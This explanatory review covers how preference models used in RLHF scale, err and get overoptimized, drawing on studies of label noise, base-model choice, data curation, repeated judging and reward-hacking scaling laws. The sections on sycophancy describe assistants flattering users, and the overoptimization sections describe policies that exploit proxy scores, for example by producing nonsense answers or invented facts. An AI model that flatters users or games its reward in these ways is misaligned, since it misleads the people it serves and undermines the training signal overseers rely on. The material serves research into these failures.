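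A preference model can get much better at picking the correct answer while its measured accuracy barely rises, because accuracy is measured against labelers' choices. Suppose that labelers pick the correct answer 55% of the time. A model that always picks it scores 55% on these pairs, and one that guesses scores 50%. The first model picks the correct answer twice as often but scores only five points higher. An effect like this could contribute to the flat results on subjective tests in WorldPM.

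### When both responses are good

Preference models are least accurate where developers of a strong policy most need them. Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They name three causes:

- **Harder judgments.** Telling two sophisticated responses apart may take more ability.
- **Fewer examples.** The training data contains few comparisons between excellent responses.
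- **Closer scores.** Two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores, so people's choices between them are harder to predict.

A larger base model should help with the harder judgments. It may also learn more from the few examples available, but collecting comparisons of better responses addresses that shortage directly.

Even a perfect preference model would be less accurate when comparing responses with closer scores. Suppose five responses to the same prompt have perfectly calibrated scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If every pair is equally likely, the higher-scoring response wins, and the model is right, 84.5% of the time. Accuracy falls to 78.1% among the three responses that score 0 or more, and to 73.1% between the top two.

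People have the same difficulty. Researchers working with Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a supervised model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two varied summaries from a single RLHF policy. The earlier formula gives an accuracy ceiling of 80% to 89% for the easy pairs and 65% to 77% for the hard ones. Improving a policy may therefore lower the highest accuracy any preference model can reach, as the policy's responses become more alike. This could explain part of the drop in accuracy that Bai and colleagues saw on comparisons from RLHF policies.

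### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

Random mistakes cancel out when a preference model learns from enough labels, but mistakes that labelers share don't. If 70% of labelers prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain correct one, a model that scores the wrong answer higher matches 70% of the labels on such pairs, while a model that scores the correct answer higher matches only 30%. As a preference model gets better at predicting labelers, it therefore also gets better at predicting their shared mistakes, which raises its measured accuracy.

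Bai and colleagues found three confident mistakes about honesty, and in each one the preference model scored an informed-sounding answer higher than an admission of ignorance. It may have learned to do this from the labels of crowdworkers who seldom checked facts, but three examples can't rule out the other explanation, that human-written responses were unlike its training data.

Researchers have studied another shared mistake, a preference for flattery, in more detail. They call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that people's choices in existing preference data favored responses that matched the user's views. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same study, both people and preference models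 often preferred a well-written sycophantic response. Many later papers took this preference as the explanation for sycophantic assistants.

#### How strongly do people reward agreement?

A response may agree with a user because the user is right, so agreement alone doesn't show flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time. The team then applied it to three datasets of human choices, including the one from Bai and colleagues.

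| | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred response agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less), all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

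In the first two datasets, when one response agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the figure was about 52%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say human feedback teaches flattery, because the gap is small and often largest where agreement is appropriate. The 23-point gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is a clear exception. They also warn that when annotators favor agreement because the users' claims are valid, a preference model trained on their choices can still learn to score agreement highly in general.

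*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that such a bias passes into the scores even in the ideal case, with unlimited labels and a preference model flexible enough to fit them exactly. Suppose labelers choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses 59% of the time. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when agreement adds log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36 points, to a response's score. A larger base model can estimate this bonus more precisely, but removing it would raise the loss.

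Balancing the data between opposing opinions doesn't remove this bias either, because it favors whatever view the user expresses, and labelers can reward agreement with both sides of a debate. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as Chatbot Arena's visitors and Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

#### Errors that labelers don't make

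Preference models can also exaggerate patterns in their training labels. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. Four preference models with 2 to 27 billion parameters differed from the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness.

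The preference for jargon was only mild in the training data. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had, on average, a slight negative correlation with being chosen by humans (−0.12) but a moderate positive correlation with being chosen by the preference models (+0.36). The models had apparently turned weak patterns in the training data into general rules.

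Increasing the base model's size is more likely to correct this kind of error, because a model that predicts labelers more accurately should exaggerate less. WorldPM's larger models relied less on length. Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged their results over models of different sizes, so those results don't show whether the same is true of other features.

The preference models chose the flattering version roughly half the time, about as often as people did. Language models acting as judges, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Developers increasingly use language models to label comparisons. *TaP* found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of labels, compared with nearly 80% for people. This greater agreement allows higher measured accuracy, but the models may agree partly because they make the same errors. A preference model trained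 and tested on their labels could look more accurate while rewarding more flattery.

#### Is flattery already in the base model?

Yang and colleagues question how much of an assistant's sycophancy comes from preference data. They tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks that measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

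This is only indirect evidence about preference models. The three families learned from comparisons through direct preference optimization and a related method, which adjust the policy without a separate preference model, so the experiment didn't measure what happens when a policy is optimized against a learned score. The tests also measured what the models wrote, and a model that writes flattery won't necessarily score it highly. But developers often build preference models from language models that have already had supervised fine-tuning, as Stiennon and colleagues did. If a tendency to favor agreement carries over with those models' layers, removing flattery from the comparisons would leave some of that tendency in place, and a larger starting model with the same tendency would be no better in this respect.

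## Can better data, a better base model or more computation replace size?

A small preference model can beat a much larger one if it starts from a better base model or learns from better comparisons. In 2025, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best open model with 70 billion. But larger models usually did better when researchers kept the data and the family of base models the same. Having a model judge the same responses several times also helps, though much less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

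### A better base model

In December 2024, half of the 30 highest-ranked preference models on RewardBench were built on a version of Meta's Llama 3. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues measured how much quality developers lost by relying on Llama 3. They built preference models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same small dataset and tuning the learning rate for each model.

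They trained every model in two ways. One used annotators' choices and the Bradley–Terry loss. The other, regression, trained the model to predict numerical ratings of the same responses for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The model's score was then a weighted sum of its predictions.

Replacing Llama with the best model in the same size group raised the RewardBench score by 3 to 14 percentage points. The 14-point gain comes from comparing a 2.6B Gemma 2 model with a 1.2B Llama, so size probably contributed. But two models of about 3B, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, also differed by 13.6 points when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, though by only 3.1 points when trained with regression.

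Alibaba's Qwen models show how much a base model can improve without growing. The table gives RewardBench scores after regression training.

| Family and release | About 0.5B | 1.5B to 1.8B | About 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5, January 2024 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2, June 2024 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 59.0 | 78.6 | 86.5 |

The 7B models improved by 11 points in eight months, and September's 1.5B model beat January's 7B model. The smallest model got slightly worse, even though Alibaba pretrained the last version on 18 trillion tokens, up from 2.4 trillion for the first. In this family, better pretraining therefore made up for a moderate lack of size but not an extreme one.

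In the published scores for all 40 models, the correlation between number of parameters and score is about 0.77 after regression training, so size alone accounts for about 59% of the variation in scores. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the correlation is only 0.29, and size accounts for about 8% of the variation. This lower correlation is weak evidence against the importance of size, because Bradley–Terry training was unstable on this small dataset. For example, the largest model, Falcon3-10B, scored 85.9 with regression and 57.7 with Bradley–Terry.

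Testing 40 models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so a way to predict which would do best would be useful. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the preference models' scores with their base models' results on more than 30 existing benchmarks. The best single predictor was ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another. Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench score, but few of their top models were also among the top models on RewardBench.

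A formula that combines the number of parameters with scores on four benchmarks did better. The benchmarks test programming (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), recognizing hate speech (ToxiGen) and following exact instructions (IFEval). On average, the formula's top 5 to 10 models overlapped with the true top 5 to 10 by 18% more than the best single benchmark's did. However, the researchers fitted the formula to the same 40 models, so it may predict new models less well.

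The base model's stage of training also affects the preference model's score. A preference model built directly from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9. One built from Tulu 3, a chat model made from the same Llama, scored 84.2 when it started from the version saved after supervised fine-tuning. Starting from the version saved after training on comparisons gave 81.6, and starting from the final version, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gave 80.2. These results come from a single line of models, but a developer who has the intermediate versions can test them with little extra work.

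### Better comparisons

Under the formula from Bai and colleagues, doubling the data gives the same gain, about one percentage point, at every model size. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), however, trained models of 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, including one from Anthropic, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. On held-out comparisons from the dataset used for training, the 7B models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones. Larger base models may already represent much of the information in the extra comparisons.

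The contents of a dataset can matter more than its size. On RewardBench, which covers tasks outside the training data, training a 7B model on more comparisons often didn't raise its score and sometimes lowered it. In one case, training on 10,000 comparisons from a safety dataset gave a better result than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

Shen and colleagues also swapped the labels on a random 30% of comparisons. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". Measuring the loss as a share of best accuracy understates it, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For example, a model that falls from 70% to 66.5% keeps 95% of its accuracy but loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing.

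Still, the Bradley–Terry loss explains why ranking survives random errors. If a share $p$ of labels favors one response and a share $f$ of all labels is swapped at random, the share that favors it becomes

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, this gives 0.66. The same response still wins, but the ideal score difference shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66. The predictions in the experiment drifted towards 50% in this way.

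Label errors in public data aren't all random, however, and Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI tried to clean them out when they built Skywork-Reward-V2. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 sources and worked through them as follows:

1. A language model describes each comparison: the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, which qualities the user wants, and how an annotator should decide.
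2. People check a starting set with the help of these descriptions, and their labels form a "gold" set for testing. Language models label a "silver" set for training.
3. The team trains a preference model on the silver set and tests it on the gold set.
4. For each gold comparison that the model gets wrong, a search retrieves eight similar ones from the unchecked pool. If the model gives the correct choice a probability $p$ above one half, the search retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up. A confident correct answer therefore brings in only one.
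5. Several language models label the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labeled ones in the prompt, and the team combines their votes. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, for eight rounds in all, which produced about 1 million comparisons.
6. The rest of the pool gets no human attention. If the best preference model so far agrees with a comparison's existing label, the label stands. Otherwise, language models decide. A separate preference model trained only on human-checked labels serves as a second filter.

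The team used the resulting 26 million comparisons to train models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The table compares three of the Qwen3 models with INF-ORM, the strongest older 70B model in the team's tests.

| Test | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | Older 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 70.9 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 73.8 |
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
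| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Factual questions in RewardBench 2 | 58.2 | 65.8 | 79.8 | 74.1 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| RM-Bench, when the worse response has the more attractive style | 54.8 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 54.0 |

The 1.7B model beat the 70B one on five of the seven benchmarks. It was 8 points behind on factual questions, which fits WorldPM's finding that a larger base model helps most when judging requires knowledge. The 8B model closed that gap. Resistance to attractive style also improved with size, but the data mattered more, since even the smallest model slightly outscored the 70B one.

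The 70B model had an older base model and different training data, so this comparison can't show how much curation helped. The team's own experiments give better evidence. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve the initial model, whereas adding curated comparisons kept improving it. About 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for an 8B model to pass the previous best 70B score.

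Careful human labeling raised the average score the most. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when annotators also saw the written descriptions, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

Some of the advantage over older models may come from training data that resembles the tests. Benchmarks reuse public prompts, and the team used a large share of the public preference data. It removed comparisons that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt and later ran stricter checks, but word matching can miss reworded questions.

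The Skywork team also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. Ahrabian and colleagues relied on RewardBench alone, so their ranking of the best base models may not hold elsewhere. In their tests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B, but with Skywork's data Llama-3.1-8B beat the newer Qwen3-8B by 6.5 points on average.

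### More computation at judging time

An ordinary preference model gives the same response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative judge can write a different argument on each attempt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built to use this variation.

The judge reads a prompt and one or more responses. It writes the principles for judging them, then a critique of the responses and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each. The team fine-tuned a 27B model on judgments that agreed with known labels, then trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the labeled best response got the highest score and −1 otherwise.

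To judge a case more carefully, the team samples up to 32 judgments, shuffling the responses each time, and adds up the scores. Suppose four judgments score responses A and B 7 and 7, 8 and 6, 6 and 7, and 8 and 7. A wins by 29 to 27, although one judgment was a tie and another favored B. The team can also use a second preference model to estimate which judgments are sound, and count only the better half. If those are the second and fourth, A wins by 16 to 13.

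On RewardBench, 32 judgments from the 27B model matched a single judgment from a model with 671 billion parameters:

| Judge | Training | Judgments | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 | 86.0 |
| 27B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27B, better half only | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 32 | 90.4 |
| 27B | Fine-tuning only | 1 | 84.5 |
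| 27B | Fine-tuning only | 8 | 85.3 |
| 236B | Fine-tuning only | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671B | Fine-tuning only | 1 | 88.4 |

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek conclude that having a model judge repeatedly can work better than using a larger model. But they lacked the resources to use reinforcement learning on the two largest models, and they fine-tuned those models on less data. Among the models trained without reinforcement learning, eight judgments from the 27B model scored the same as one from the 236B model and 3 points below the 671B model.

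Writing 32 judgments with the 27-billion-parameter model takes more computation than writing one of the same length with the 671-billion-parameter model, especially since the larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the smaller model needs much less memory and can write its judgments in parallel.

Repeated judging helped least on questions with known answers. On a benchmark of mathematics, programming, expert knowledge and exact instructions, one sampled judgment was right 59.5% of the time, and adding up 32 judgments raised this only to 60.4%. If each judgment had an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of nine would be right 73% of the time, so the judge must have been repeating most of its mistakes. More attempts rarely produced the correct answer it lacked, but when the team gave it a correct reference answer, its accuracy rose to 91.6%.

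Longer reasoning can help a judge with questions it is able to work out, but it is a poor substitute for size on questions of knowledge. The Skywork team lists results for OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with known answers. From low to high reasoning effort, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning and from 83.3% to 100% on programming, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge.

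*CE-RM* (2026) applies a similar method to a 4B judge that writes its criteria before evaluating the response. Averaging two or four scores improved its results, and it outscored some much larger judges that compare responses in pairs. The gains were clearest on three benchmarks that don't allow for ties. Whole-number scores often tie, and averaging breaks most of those ties, so part of the improvement doesn't reflect better understanding.

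### Spending a fixed budget

These studies allow a rough comparison of how much each change helps. The gains below are in percentage points and come from different benchmarks, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Change | Gain | Held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling the base model's size (Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B) | about 2.2 per doubling | Data and model family |
| Giving annotators descriptions and tools | 2.8 | Base model |
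| Using Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen3 at 8B | 6.5 | Data |
| Adding up 32 judgments instead of using one | 1.1 | Judge |
| The same, counting only the better half | 2.9 | Judge |

The DeepSeek team reports the last two gains as 3.1 and 4.9 points because it measures them against a single randomly sampled judgment. The baseline in the table is the judge's single most probable judgment, which is more accurate and takes the same amount of computation.

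A team should probably try a better base model first, since one of the same size takes no more computation to run. Training and testing five candidates would take about 560 GPU-hours at the rate of the 40-model study. The team should train and test them on its own comparisons, because the best base model changed with the data.

Next, the team could train a preference model on a tenth and then a quarter of its comparisons, as Shen and colleagues suggest for new datasets. If accuracy has already leveled off, more of the same data is unlikely to help much, and better labels or comparisons closer to the intended task are more promising. If the remaining errors are mostly factual, a larger base model is the better choice.

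The extra computation for repeated judging recurs with every response. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million responses. Judging them in pairs, eight times per pair, would take eight million written judgments. The method is more practical for labeling a dataset, which a team does only once. A smaller preference model can then learn from the labels.

None of these studies trained a 70B model on Skywork's 26 million comparisons. A team that can afford a 70B model therefore has little reason to assume that good data would make one unnecessary.

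## What happens when a policy is trained against a weak preference model?

Askell and colleagues expected a policy to improve only about as far as its preference model can recognize good behavior. By itself, this limit would cause a policy trained against a weak preference model to improve for a while and then stop.

The result can be worse, and the same team saw an early sign of this in their code-ranking tests. Giving a reliable preference model more attempts to rank should never make its top choice less likely to work. With some of their models it sometimes did, which the team calls a robustness failure.

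A search for high scores also finds responses that the preference model overrates. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but outscores every good one. Best-of-4 returns such a response 0.4% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward these responses more gradually. Overoptimization begins when further searching adds more overrated responses than good ones, so true quality levels off or falls.

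### Measuring the damage with a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this depends on the preference model's size. Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human labels, so they used a gold model, a preference model whose scores count as the truth for the purposes of the experiment. Theirs was the 6B preference model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons with no noise in the labels. The team held back 10% for testing and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. (Two even smaller proxies barely beat guessing, so the team left them out.)

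They then optimized a 1.2B-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty. The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as N grew.

| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
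| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A swirling cloud that stirs up sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Between N = 10 and N = 100, the proxy score nearly quadrupled while the answer went from correct to nonsense about tornadoes. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

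### The two laws

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-N the divergence needs no measuring, because the standard formula depends only on N:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. They found that the gold score $R$ then follows

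$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how steeply quality rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends back down.

There is a theoretical reason to measure distance by the square root. Suppose that a preference model is perfect and that the initial policy's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. This slides the whole bell curve up by $\sigma^2/\lambda$, at a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

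$$\text{gain} = \sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}} = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$$

so the gain is proportional to $d$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for any distribution of scores and show that it reduces to this one for bell curves. With a perfect preference model, then, the line never bends. The $\beta$ terms describe what an imperfect one costs.

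To find the best-of-N peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta - \beta\log d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

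In a made-up best-of-N case with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks at $d = 2$ with a gain of 0.8 standard deviations. Halving $\beta$ doubles both numbers, to a gain of 1.6 at $d = 4$. Reaching that peak is impractical, because the divergence there is 16, which would take about 24 million responses per prompt. The table shows the gain for more realistic values of N.

| N | $d$ | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.1 |
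| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 1.53 |

Someone who only ever uses best-of-4 would hardly notice the better preference model. At N = 1,000 it nearly doubles the gain.

The peak is more sensitive to $\beta$ for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, cutting $\beta$ by 10% moves the reinforcement learning peak 40% further out and raises it by about 26%. The same cut moves the best-of-N peak only 11% further out and raises it by 11%.

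The team chose the form of the best-of-N law after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then ran best-of-60,000 and found that the law still held. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. The team settled on it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't be right at the very start of training because it has infinite slope at $d = 0$.

### What a larger proxy changes

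The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With both methods, $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size.

That last result implies that policies trained against weak and strong proxies should be about equally good at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero and the formula gives a gain of $\alpha$ whatever the proxy's size. A gap in quality appears only as training continues, and it is proportional to $d \log d$. A developer who tests an early version of a policy could therefore easily miss that the preference model is weak.

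With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and the policies optimized against them barely improved. Past that threshold all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. A loss of 0.693 corresponds to guessing, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found it strange that larger proxies didn't cross the threshold with noticeably fewer comparisons. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be a quirk of the setup.

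"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" hypothesizes that two preference models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, even if one reached that loss by being larger and the other by training on more data. The paper describes its evidence for this as weak.

The team compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's weaknesses faster. The 6B policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The team tested only two sizes, however, and a later study points the other way. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a 4B judge that reasons before its verdict, the 8B policy peaked near step 130 and the 4B policy near step 320. They measured training steps rather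 than KL divergence and used a different training algorithm, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that best-of-N came close to the theoretical maximum gain for its divergence, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

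In their experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given divergence and only stopped the policy earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Noise and unfamiliar responses

Two different things go wrong as optimization proceeds, and only one of them can explain why quality falls.

The first is ordinary noise. Suppose that the proxy score equals true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$, both following bell curves centered on zero. Picking responses with high proxy scores picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected quality of a response with proxy score $s$ is

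$$E[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error have equal variance, a response with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. With a better proxy, whose error has a quarter of that variance, the expected quality is 3.2. Expected quality rises with the score in both cases, so this kind of noise makes the gain smaller than the scores suggest but can't make quality decline.

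The decline must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to unfamiliar responses. A proxy learns from responses that the initial policy wrote. If longer answers were usually better among those, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, which is harmless until the policy starts writing answers longer than any in the data. The team had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments. They interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting losses to noise and $\beta$ as reflecting failures on unfamiliar responses. Because $\beta$ falls as proxies get larger, this interpretation implies that larger proxies are more accurate outside their training data.

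*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of such a failure. Asked which airport is closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single small preference model named the right one, apparently invented two commuter rail lines, and then repeated that the airport is a major hub until the answer filled a long paragraph.

The reassuring result about noise can also fail when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few responses have enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) considers this case. Suppose the initial policy writes a certain worthless response once in a billion attempts, and the preference model gives it a score of 10,000. If training raises its probability to one in a thousand, the average score rises by 10 while the KL divergence is only about 0.013. A KL penalty would be very small, and the average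 user would see no improvement. Capping the scores prevents this, as does any reward without heavy tails. Even where such a policy exists, real training may not find it, according to the paper.

### How far do M comparisons justify training?

Gao and colleagues found that more data raised the peak, but they couldn't find a clean formula for it. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their result that achievable improvement grows with the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, holds when the policy may move as far as it likes. The full law also includes a KL budget $K$:

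$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain in true quality, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality across responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. This share is a proxy for how well comparisons on one prompt generalize to another.

The proof treats each limit separately. To get the limit from $K$, start with a policy that knows nothing about quality, so that the quality of its response follows a bell curve. A standard inequality says that for any quantity $f$, its average under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. Let $f$ be $t$ times the response's quality above average, for some positive number $t$. The inequality becomes

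$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every positive $t$, and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes the right side as small as possible, namely $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from $M$ comes from the counting argument described earlier, with the factor $p$ included. The comparisons can cover $2M$ responses, but only about $2pM$ of them suit a given prompt. Choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

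Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can nearly reach these limits. Their method compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking. It then randomly draws about $e^K$ of the responses that suit the prompt and returns the best one, which stays within the KL budget. The gain has the same form as the upper limit, with $\sqrt{M}$ in place of $M$ inside the logarithm, so for large budgets the two differ by a factor of at most about 1.4. The same law holds for labels with Bradley–Terry noise, but only with a larger number of comparisons.

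The divergence budget $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while any optimization beyond this budget can only exploit the preference model's errors. If $pM$ is 1,000, the budget is about 6.9, and ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3. In best-of-N sampling, the divergence is roughly $\log N - 1$, so $N$ should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

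Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so a developer can't simply calculate when to stop. The law also predicts that quality levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Part of the reason for the difference is that the proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores a response at its expected quality given the data and so scores anything unknown as average. A real preference model can give an unfamiliar response a very high score.

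The law doesn't include the size of the base model. If a larger base model generalizes better between prompts, it might act like a larger $p$. But $p$ is inside the logarithm too, so by this formula doubling $p$ would help no more than doubling the data.

#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested how the law depends on $M$. They used 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with 300 comparisons each, and increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average score that the 70B gold model gave at any N. They also tried "tilting", which reweights the same responses by their proxy scores to imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The table gives the $R^2$ of several formulas for how this highest score grows with $M$, where 1 is a perfect fit.

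| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
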